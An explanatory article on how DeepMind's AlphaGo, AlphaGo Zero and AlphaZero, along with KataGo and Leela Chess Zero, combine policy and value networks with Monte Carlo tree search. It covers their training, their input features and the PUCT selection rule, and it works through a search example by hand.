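# AlphaGo and AlphaZero: how a network combined with search differs from a network alone

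## Go, look-ahead and the programs compared here

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are board-game programs that DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, published between 2016 and 2018. All three play Go, and AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Each program combines a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of numbers set by training) with a search, which looks ahead by trying out moves and replies before the program plays a move. The network can also choose moves without the search, but it then plays much worse.

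In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing they occupy or surround. The second player also receives extra points as compensation, typically 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw. Both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, so Go, like chess, is a game of perfect information.

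### The size of the game tree

Every position in such a game has a definite result under perfect play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, give the rule for finding it. If the game is over in position $s$, the value $v^*(s)$ is simply the outcome $z$ for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Otherwise

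$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[-v^*(f(s,a))\right]$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the position that move $a$ leads to. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A computer that followed this rule from the empty board down to every possible ending would play perfectly.

A program can't look ahead to every possible ending because there are too many. With $b$ legal moves per turn and $d$ turns per game, there are about $b^d$ possible sequences of moves. Chess has roughly 35 moves a turn and 80 turns, or about $10^{123}$ sequences. Go has about 250 moves a turn and 150 turns, or about $10^{360}$ sequences. Some descriptions of Go, such as Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, give a smaller figure, $10^{170}$. This is the number of arrangements of stones on the board, which is smaller because many different orders of play lead to the same arrangement.

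IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the best Go programs of 2015 still played like strong amateurs. Go programs lagged because they could not narrow the search as well as chess programs could. The size of the game tree alone does not explain the gap, since the chess tree is also too large to search in full. There are two general ways to narrow the search.

One way to shorten the search is to look only a few moves ahead and judge the position reached, instead of playing to the end. Chess programmers could write such a judgement by hand, using features that strong players recognised. Most researchers thought this was intractable for Go, where all stones are alike and the fate of a group may depend on much later moves. The other way is to consider fewer moves at each turn. Looking four moves ahead in Go involves about 3.9 billion sequences if the program tries every move,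 but 625 if it tries five plausible moves at each turn. However fast the computer is, the search can go wrong if the judgement is wrong or the shortlist omits the right move.

Before AlphaGo, Go programs lacked a good way to judge positions directly, so they estimated who was winning by averaging the results of *rollouts*, which are fast, rough playouts to the end of the game. AlphaGo kept the rollouts and added neural networks, one to judge positions and one to propose moves. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European champion than Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

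### The basic terms

A *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. On an empty board, it might give 20% to a point near one corner and almost nothing to a point on the edge. A *value network* takes a position and predicts who will win, as a number from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). In a game without draws, +0.6 corresponds to winning 80% of the time. The first AlphaGo had a separate network for each task. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have one network with two outputs, but the names are still useful for those outputs.

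A *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. It takes the same amount of computation however complicated the position is. In the first AlphaGo, a forward pass of the policy network took 3 milliseconds. A *bare network* picks its move from a single forward pass, usually the move with the highest probability.

A *search* uses many forward passes to choose one move. If the policy network favours a capture, for example, the search might play it out on an internal board, find a reply that takes the capturing stones, and turn to another move. The programs here use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations one line at a time and explores promising lines more. Each trip down the tree to a new position and back is a *simulation*. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds for each move of its training games, so it called the network roughly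 1,600 times per move, compared with once for a network alone.

*Self-play* is training on games that a program plays against itself. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games in its first training run, which lasted about three days. No human took part, since the rules alone determine who won each game.

*Elo ratings* measure playing strength by results. If one player is rated $D$ points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

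$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A rating lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and 400 points about 91%. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested one chess network on Lichess, a free chess site, where it earned a rating of 2,895 against humans and 2,299 against other programs. They suspect, among other things, that humans resign lost games that programs would play out, and that the two pools play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. A Go rating from DeepMind's internal tournaments is even less comparable with a chess rating on Lichess. Strong chess players also draw so often that rating gaps are smaller than they would be in Go.

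### The versions and their matches

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four versions of AlphaGo, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the full evaluation of AlphaZero. The hardware listed below is what each program ran on during play. GPUs are graphics chips that also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks.

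| Program | Date | Training data | Hardware in play | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | January–May 2017 | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 60–0 online against top professionals; won its match with Ke Jie |
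| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee; 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero | December 2017; full results December 2018 | Self-play only, separately for each game | 4 TPUs | Beat leading chess and shogi programs and a version of AlphaGo Zero |

Fan Hui was the reigning European champion, and the match was the first in which a program beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, was a much harder opponent. AlphaGo's best-known move against Lee was move 37 of the second game, and Lee's move 78 came in the fourth, the only game AlphaGo lost. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing either move at 1 in 10,000. In May 2017, AlphaGo played a best-of-three match in Wuzhen against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and secured the match by winning the first two games, as Fortune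 reported in *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017). Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, identify the winner as the Master version.

Accounts of Master's training differ. According to American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017), David Silver, the project's lead researcher, told an audience in Wuzhen that the program which beat Ke Jie had learned entirely from the games of earlier AlphaGo versions. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, which appeared five months later and is more detailed, Master's training began with human games, and the program kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and hand-designed input features. Even if the journal's account is right, the earlier AlphaGo versions had started from human play, so AlphaGo Zero, rather than Master, is the first program that can count as free of human data.

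AlphaGo Zero's two results come from separate training runs. The version that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 had trained for three days. The version that beat Master 89–11 had a network twice as deep and had trained for 40 days. AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the three-day version, so that match does not show that AlphaZero was the strongest Go program DeepMind had built.

In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, that year's computer shogi champion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which first announced AlphaZero, reported earlier, shorter matches of 100 games at one minute per move. In the chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost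 none. The later matches gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and are much stronger evidence.

AlphaZero used the four TPUs in the table to play, while DeepMind used 5,000 to generate the training games. AlphaZero is a training method rather than a single player. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, for about 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go, and the chess network cannot play Go.

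### KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

Outside researchers have done most of the later experiments on two open programs of the same design, because anyone can download their code and trained networks. One of them, KataGo, plays Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes training it from random play for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, about 1.4 GPU-years in all. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, but the chips differ, so the comparison is rough. Wu also estimates that KataGo needed about fifty times less computation than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's method. Part of that reduction came from knowledge specific to Go, such as having the network predict who will own each point of the board, so KataGo's method is not quite as general as AlphaZero's. KataGo's training has continued since then. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*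 (2022), which looked for weaknesses in Go programs, chose KataGo because it was the strongest one publicly available, and puts the training of its latest networks at over 15,000 GPU-days.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) does the same for chess, using computing time that volunteers donate. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes its training, which follows AlphaZero's. The policy output learns to match the moves the search examined most, and the value output learns to predict the result of the game. The newer Leela networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, while AlphaZero used convolutional networks, an older type from image recognition.

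Leela with its search is very strong but no longer ahead of Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes an April 2026 rating list that has Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small, fast neural network, so this is no longer a contest between a network and handwritten rules. New work still builds on the DeepMind design. For example, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes AlphaZero as its framework and KataGo as its closest precedent.

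### Three meanings of "without search"

Researchers describe quite different players as playing "without search", and their results answer different questions.

Some networks have never learned from a tree search at all. The policy network of the first AlphaGo is the clearest case. It learned to predict the moves of human experts, and then improved by playing against earlier copies of itself, with every move coming straight from the network. This bare network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. So a network can beat a searching program without any search in its own history, if the searching program is weak enough. (The human experts had looked ahead before choosing their moves, and some of that presumably reached the network through their games.)

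Other networks learn from search and then play without it. During training, AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate the moves favored by the search. Silver and colleagues later entered this network in a tournament by itself, where it chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. It is also a bare network, but it had already learned some of what the search found. Comparing it with the full AlphaGo Zero therefore measures only what search adds during a game. Search also contributed to training, since without it the network would have had different and probably worse moves to learn from.

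A player that looks one move ahead does more than a bare network, although papers often list it under "no search". It tries each legal move on an internal board, runs the value network on the resulting position, and picks the move that gives the opponent the lowest value. This takes one forward pass per legal move, about 30 in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. It also requires the rules of the game, to work out what each move leads to.

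"AlphaZero without search" can refer to either of two players that differ considerably in strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's policy network alone had a rating of 1,777, and its value network, applied to every legal move, had 1,992. A gap of 215 points means that the second player would score about 78% against the first. The Leela Chess Zero developers found a similar difference on chess puzzles. In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), they put the advantage of checking every move with the value network at about 150 Elo points, but said this method was "quite a bit slower".

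Ruoss and colleagues' own chess network fits none of these descriptions neatly. It learned from about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, so its training depended heavily on another program's search. During play, it evaluates each legal move separately, taking the current position and the move as input and estimating the chance of winning. It never sets up a future position, so it can fairly be called searchless. But it needs about as many forward passes per move as the one-move look-ahead does, and a comparison with a bare policy network has to allow for that.

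## What the policy and value networks learn

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's four components one after another: a policy network that imitates human experts, a faster but much weaker policy for rollouts, a second policy network that improves on the first through self-play, and a value network (Silver et al., 2016). AlphaGo Zero later replaced all four with a single network.

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training program compares the network's output with a target and changes every weight slightly to bring the output closer to the target. The four components differ mainly in their targets and in the positions they trained on.

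### Imitating experts

The first policy network learned to predict human players' moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. The data set contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. DeepMind set aside one million positions for testing and added all eight rotations and reflections of every position, since the rules of Go are the same in each.

The input was a stack of 48 grids, each the size of the board and each marking one kind of fact about the position. It passed through 13 convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the board and computes the same weighted sum at every point, so a filter that detects a pattern in one corner can also detect it in the other three. The last layer gives each point a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

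With $\sigma$ for the weights, $s$ for the position and $a$ for the expert's move, the update is

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

Each training step makes the expert's move slightly more probable and the other moves less probable. The push on the move's score is proportional to $1 - p_\sigma(a \mid s)$, so it is strong when the network gave the expert's move a probability of 10% and weak when it gave 90%. DeepMind ran 340 million of these steps, with 16 positions in each, over about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

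The policy network correctly predicted 57.0% of expert moves on the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. This network was larger than the one AlphaGo used in its match, and its output was averaged over all eight orientations of the board. The match network reached 55.4%. No network could predict every expert move, because strong players often choose different moves in the same position.

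Small gains in accuracy made a large difference in play. The match network had 192 filters per layer. A network with 256 predicted 55.9% of the moves, half a percentage point more, and won 67% of its games against the match network when both played without search.

### A fast policy for rollouts

A rollout can easily last 200 moves. At 3 milliseconds a move, the policy network would need more than half a second to finish one, so DeepMind trained a much simpler policy, with no layers, for rollouts. For each candidate move, it checks which of about 110,000 small patterns the move matches and adds up one learned weight for each match. It then converts the moves' totals into probabilities. Most of the patterns are arrangements of stones in the 3-by-3 square around the move, or in a diamond of 12 points around the opponent's last move.

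The rollout policy is trained with the same update rule as before, on 8 million positions from a second server, Tygem. It predicts only 24.2% of expert moves, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, about 1/1,500 of the network's time. The detailed results in the paper give 4.8 milliseconds for the match network, which would make the ratio larger. One processor thread could play about 1,000 complete rollouts a second from an empty board.

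Even a weak rollout policy is useful because every rollout ends in a finished game, which the program can score exactly by the rules. Any error in the evaluation comes from the moves played during the rollout.

### Learning from wins and losses

Training the network to imitate experts rewards it as much for predicting an expert's mistake as for predicting a winning move. In the third step, DeepMind therefore copied the supervised network and trained the copy to win games.

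The copy played against earlier versions of itself, which the training program drew at random from a pool. Every 500 rounds, the current version joined the pool. With a single opponent, the network might have learned tricks that work only against that opponent. At the end of each game, the program replayed the moves and changed the weights $\rho$ according to

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

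where $a_t$ is the move the network played at turn $t$ and $z_t$ is the result for the player who made it, +1 or −1. This is the supervised rule with two changes: the network's own move takes the place of the expert's, and the result multiplies the update. After a win, every move the winner played becomes more probable, and after a loss, every move the loser played becomes less so. Researchers call this method *policy gradient* learning.

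This is a crude way to assign credit, since a blunder in a game that was won also becomes more probable. It works because good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, and over enough games the difference accumulates. On a second run, DeepMind reduced the noise by replacing $z_t$ with $z_t - v(s_t)$, where $v$ is the value network's prediction, which brought a small improvement. If $v(s_t)$ is +0.8, a win multiplies the update by 0.2 and a loss multiplies it by −1.8. The whole step used 1.28 million games and took one day, compared with three weeks for imitation.

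The new policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. As mentioned earlier, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi without using search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, treats the second result as a sign of how much self-play matters, because a network with only supervised training had won just 11% against Pachi. That comparison overstates the effect of self-play, because the 11% comes from an older network in a 2015 paper. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, AlphaGo's own supervised network won 55% against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move, four times as many as in the 85% test. Better supervised training therefore explains a good part of the rise from 11% to 85%, and the 80% win rate against the supervised policy is a better measure of what self-play added.

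The supervised policy worked better in AlphaGo's search than the reinforcement-learning policy, even though the latter was stronger without search. AlphaGo used the reinforcement-learning policy mainly to generate games for training the value network.

### Training the value network

The value network predicts the result of a game that continues from a given position with one particular policy playing both sides:

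$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[z_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_{t \ldots T} \sim p\right]$$

Here $p$ is the self-play policy and $T$ is the end of the game. The ideal target would be $v^*(s)$, the result under perfect play, but nobody can compute that for Go. $v^p$ can differ from $v^*$. For example, if a group of stones survives only through a long, exact sequence that the policy usually misses, the group counts as dead in $v^p$.

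The network resembles the policy network up to its last few layers, which reduce everything to one number. Its weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\left(z - v_\theta(s)\right)$$

so a prediction of +0.6 moves up slightly after a win and down four times as far after a loss.

DeepMind first trained the value network on every position from the KGS games, each paired with the result of its game. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. This gap showed that the network was *overfitting*, memorising results instead of learning to judge positions.

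The value network overfitted because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and all share the same result. The 29.4 million positions therefore contained only 160,000 separate results, about one for every 184 positions. The network could lower its training error by recognising which game a position came from, which doesn't help with a new game. The policy network had less of this problem because every position came with its own expert move.

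The remedy was to play 30 million new games and keep one position from each. The training program built every game in three parts:

1. It picked a turn number $U$ at random between 1 and 450 and let the supervised policy play the first $U-1$ moves.
2. It played one legal move completely at random and recorded the position that followed.
3. It let the self-play policy finish the game for both sides, and stored the result with the recorded position.

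The first two parts add variety. The random move often produces a lopsided position, and a search reaches many such positions when it tries bad moves. The third part keeps the training target unbiased, because every move after the recorded position comes from the policy whose results the network should predict.

With these data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The small gap between the two shows that the remedy worked. The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the first test used human games and the second used self-play.

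Silver and colleagues compared the value network with rollouts by testing how well each predicted the winner from positions in human expert games. One forward pass of the value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as 100 rollouts with the strong self-play policy and used 15,000 times less computation. That factor is about what one would expect, since 100 rollouts of 150 moves each take 15,000 forward passes.

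The method was practical only because the games took little compute, with one forward pass per move. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, was already trained differently. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from fast games played by the full program, including search, and DeepMind repeated the procedure several times.

### The 48 input planes

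Each of the 48 grids, or *planes*, holds a 0 or a 1 for every point on the board. Three mark the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Eight record how recently each stone was played. Another eight count the *liberties* of each connected group of stones, which are the empty points next to the group that the opponent must fill to capture it. Three sets of eight describe the result of a move at each point: how many stones it would capture, how many of the player's stones it would expose to capture, and how many liberties the new group would have. One plane marks moves that are legal and do not fill in the player's own safe spaces, and two have the same value at every point. The value network had one more plane showing which colour is to move, because the second player's compensation points affect who wins.

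The last two planes concern *ladders*. In a ladder, one player threatens capture with every move while the other escapes by one stone at a time, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. A distant stone in its path can reverse the outcome. Ladders are hard for a convolutional network of this size because the score of a move depends only on input from within 13 lines of it. The first layer carries information two lines across the board, and each of the next eleven carries it one more. DeepMind used a small hand-written search to work out the ladders and added the results to the input. The 2016 policy network therefore received the results of a specialised look-ahead even when it played "without search".

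Silver and colleagues also trained networks on fewer planes. Those listed below are all the same size as the match network, and the last column gives their results against it when both sides played without search.

| Input | Expert moves predicted | Games won against the match network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 planes: stones only | 47.6% | 25% |
| 12 planes: also how recent each stone is | 54.7% | 30% |
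| 20 planes: also liberties | 54.7% | 38% |
| 48 planes: everything | 55.4% | 50% (the same network) |

The inputs that most improve a policy network's accuracy at predicting human moves are not the ones that most improve its play. Move history added seven points of accuracy but only five points to the win rate, probably because human players often reply near the last move, so a network given that move's location can predict the reply without judging whether it is good. The hand-coded tactical planes added less than one point of accuracy but raised the win rate from 30% to 50%.

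### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollout policy and the hand-coded planes. Its input has 17 planes. Eight show the current player's stones now and at the previous seven turns, eight show the opponent's, and one gives the colour to move. The input includes past positions because Go forbids some repetitions of them, so the current position alone does not determine which moves are legal.

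The network is a *residual* network, a type from image recognition. It begins with one convolutional layer of 256 filters and continues with 19 blocks, or 39 in the larger version. Each block passes its input through two further convolutional layers and then adds the original input back to the outcome:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x + F(x)\right)$$

$F$ stands for the two layers, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each block therefore has to learn only a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. The smaller version has 39 convolutional layers in its main body, enough for information from any point on the board to reach any other.

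After the last block, the network splits into two short branches. The policy branch gives a probability to each of 362 moves, one for every point and one for passing. The value branch gives a single number. Both train at the same time, on the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same error used to train the earlier value network. The second is the 2016 imitation loss, with the expert's move replaced by $\pi$, the move probabilities from AlphaGo Zero's own search. The third penalizes large weights, which reduces overfitting.

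DeepMind also trained this network on the KGS games, with the human moves as $\pi$. It predicted 60.4% of the test moves. Its value error was 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing, so the overfitting of 2016 had nearly disappeared, even though the network trained on every position in games from the same server. (The two papers may scale their errors differently, but that would not change the size of the gap relative to the errors.) Silver and colleagues credit the shared network and the low weight they gave the value error, one hundredth of normal. With that weight, the shared layers learned mostly from the moves, and each position has its own move as a target.

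The network trained by self-play learned something different from the one trained to copy human moves. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 49.0% of the moves, compared with 54.3% for the human-trained network, but it was better at predicting who won, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207.

To test whether it helps for the policy and value to share a network, DeepMind trained combined and separate networks on the same 2 million self-play games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and it made the full program stronger by about 600 Elo points. Part of the gain comes from speed, since one forward pass produces both the policy and the value. Silver and colleagues argue that the larger part comes from training one network on two tasks, which forces it to find features that serve both and carry over better to new positions.

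A newer experiment suggests that more of the benefit of shared layers comes from speed. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained players for 9-by-9 Go through self-play without search. After 200 million moves, the player with separate networks won 61% of its games against a fixed opponent, and the player with shared layers won 53%. After 800 million moves, both won 89%. But separate networks need about twice the computation, and when both players had used the same amount, the one with shared layers won 80% and the other 61%. The two experiments may not conflict, because DeepMind used a fixed set of games, which a network can overfit, whereas Ota and colleagues' players kept generating new ones.

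It is less clear whether the network needs two outputs. It could instead predict the result of each possible move, and a program could read both the best move and the value of the position from those predictions. When Ota and colleagues merged the two output branches in this way, their player became much weaker. However, *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a network of this kind that reached about the level of the first AlphaGo on the full board. It had only two input planes, one for the stones and any point the repetition rule forbids, and one for the colour to move. Training took five months on seven GPUs and used no search. One output is therefore enough for very strong play, though this result does not show that it is better than two.

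### The shortage of game results

The combined network reduced overfitting, but the cause remained because each game still yields only one result. Keeping just one position per game was impractical for AlphaGo Zero, because each move of its training games took 1,600 simulations. Instead, it drew training positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also mixes positions from many games, so that near-identical neighbours don't dominate a training step. Mixing spreads out positions that share a result, but it adds no new results. When Wu tested KataGo with longer searches, and so with fewer games for the same computation, the network overfitted badly, and doubling the pool of recent positions seems to have only partly fixed this.

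KataGo extracts more from each game by also training its network to predict the final score and the eventual owner of every point. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the error was. But the predicted owners differ most from the actual ones in that corner, so training corrects the network's judgment there. In training runs of about two days, KataGo needed roughly 1.65 times as much self-play to reach the same strength without these targets. Wu also brought back some of the inputs that AlphaGo Zero had discarded, including liberties and ladders. Without them and two small shortcuts for ending games, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much self-play. Ladders are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the stones, learned them late in its training.

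Many chess games end in a draw, so a value of 0 can describe either an almost certain draw or a position that either side may win. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* therefore predicts separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. It trains on all three, but its search uses a single value, the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss.

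## How the tree search uses the networks

During a game, the policy network guides which moves the search examines, and the value network evaluates the positions they lead to. Neither has to be right every time, because the search can return to a move and look further ahead. AlphaGo Zero has the simplest version of this search, and AlphaZero's is nearly the same.

### One simulation

The search begins with a tree that contains only the current position, called the *root*. For every legal move $a$ in every position $s$ of the tree, the program stores four numbers:

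- $N(s,a)$, the visit count, is the number of simulations that have passed through the move.
- $W(s,a)$ is the sum of the values that those simulations returned.
- $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$ is their average.
- $P(s,a)$, the prior, is the probability that the policy network gave the move before the search examined it.

A simulation has four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score at each position until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
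2. **Expand.** It adds entries for all the legal moves in the new position, with $N$, $W$ and $Q$ set to zero.
3. **Evaluate.** It runs the network on the new position, which gives a value $v$ for the position and a prior for each move. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead.
4. **Back up.** It returns to the root along the same path. For each move on the way, it adds 1 to $N$ and the value to $W$, and recalculates $Q$.

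The value changes sign at each step back up the tree because the players alternate. Suppose a simulation follows White's move, Black's reply and another White move, and the network values the new position at +0.4 for Black, who moves next. The program then adds −0.4 to each of the White moves and +0.4 to Black's reply.

Each simulation adds at most one position to the tree. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so 1,600 simulations would be enough to try every move once and every reply to about five of them. A useful search therefore has to be very selective.

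### Which move to examine next

The score in the first step is $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. $Q$ favours moves that have done well so far, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

This rule is called PUCT. The bonus is proportional to the prior, so at equal visit counts a move with a prior of 0.3 gets thirty times the bonus of one with 0.01. Dividing by $1 + N$ shrinks the bonus as the move gets more visits, and the first visit cuts it in half. The square root is of the total visits to all moves in the position, so the bonus of a move that the search has passed over grows slowly until the search tries it. When the search keeps choosing a move, that move's visit count grows faster than the square root, so its bonus fades and its score comes to depend mostly on $Q$.

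The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. AlphaGo used $c = 5$ against Fan Hui, which the textbook *Learning to Play* calls highly explorative, since earlier Go programs typically started from 0.1 or 1. But the bonus in those programs did not include a prior. For a move with a prior of 0.02, AlphaGo's $c \cdot P$ is only 0.1. The best constant also depends on the length of the search. The same textbook describes a tree search for simplifying a large polynomial that worked best with a constant of about 0.4 for 300 steps and between 0.7 and 1.2 for 3,000 steps.

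The older rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), gives each move the score

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position. An unvisited move has $N = 0$ and so an infinite bonus, which means that the search must try every move once before it tries any move twice. On a Go board, that takes about 250 simulations for each position in the tree. PUCT can leave most moves untried, and this is how the policy network narrows the search.

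The disadvantage is that the search may take very long to try a good move with a low prior. With $c = 1$ and another move holding a $Q$ of 0.5, a move with a prior of 0.001 has to wait for at least 250,000 simulations, since $0.001 \times \sqrt{250{,}000} = 0.5$. (During training, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that it sometimes tries such moves.)

PUCT is still the usual choice in programs of this kind. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) proposes rules that also account for how much a move's returned values vary, since an average of widely varying values is less certain. These rules matched or outperformed the corresponding rules without variance on a range of benchmarks, without extra computation.

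### A worked example

Suppose the root has three legal moves. The policy network prefers A, but B is better:

| Move | Prior $P$ | Value returned by each visit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Let $c = 1$ and let unvisited moves have $Q = 0$. The root's own evaluation counts as one visit in the total. (The formula printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper adds up only the moves' visits. On the first simulation this total is zero, so every bonus would be zero and the priors could not affect the choice.) The scores before each simulation are:

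| Simulation | Total visits | A: $Q + U$ | B: $Q + U$ | C: $Q + U$ | Move chosen | Visits afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.141 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.446 | 0.520 | 0.173 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.547 | 0.724 | 0.224 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.590 | 0.684 | 0.245 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
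| 7 | 7 | 0.629 | 0.659 | 0.265 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.283 | A | 3, 5, 0 |

Before the third simulation, A has two visits and a score of $0.1 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{3}/3 = 0.446$. B has no visits and a score of $0.3 \times \sqrt{3} = 0.520$, so the search tries B before it has any evidence that B is good. The visit returns 0.5, which raises B's score to 0.8. Each further visit to B shrinks its bonus and lowers its score, while A's score rises, until the search returns to A in the eighth simulation.

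B now has 5 visits and A has 3, so the search ranks B above A, the network's first choice. If the example continues in the same way, A has 7 visits and B has 25 after 32 simulations, and C gets its first visit in the 33rd.

In a real search, a move doesn't return the same value every time, because each visit ends in a different position, often a deeper one. B might return 0.5 at first and much less once the search finds a strong reply. For example, Silver and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's search in one of its chess games against Stockfish, at five points between 100 and 1 million simulations. The search considered advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually moved a pawn to d5 instead.

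### Which move to play

When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the move with the highest $Q$. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues explain that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. A move with a single visit may have a $Q$ of 0.7 because the network misjudged one position. A move with 900 visits and a $Q$ of 0.55 is much safer, because its average is based on hundreds of positions. The search visited it that often only because its score stayed high as the search looked further ahead.

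The move with the most visits sometimes does not have the highest $Q$, because the search has only recently found a promising alternative. In the example, A has more visits after three simulations, but B has the higher $Q$. The version of AlphaGo that played matches searched for longer in such cases. Here, after two more simulations, B has both more visits and the higher $Q$.

### Rollouts in the first AlphaGo

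The first AlphaGo judged each new position in two ways. It ran the value network, and it played one rollout. It then combined the network's value $v$ with the rollout's result $z$, which was +1 or −1:

$$V = (1 - \lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

DeepMind set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the network's value and the rollout result equal weight. If the network's value is +0.4, a won rollout makes $V$ equal to +0.7 and a lost one makes it −0.3. A single $V$ is a poor estimate of the position's value, but the search averages many of them.

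AlphaGo with this mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' different weaknesses. The value network may misjudge the position, while a rollout scores the end of the game exactly but gets there through weak moves. Combining them can therefore help, as long as they don't tend to be wrong about the same positions.

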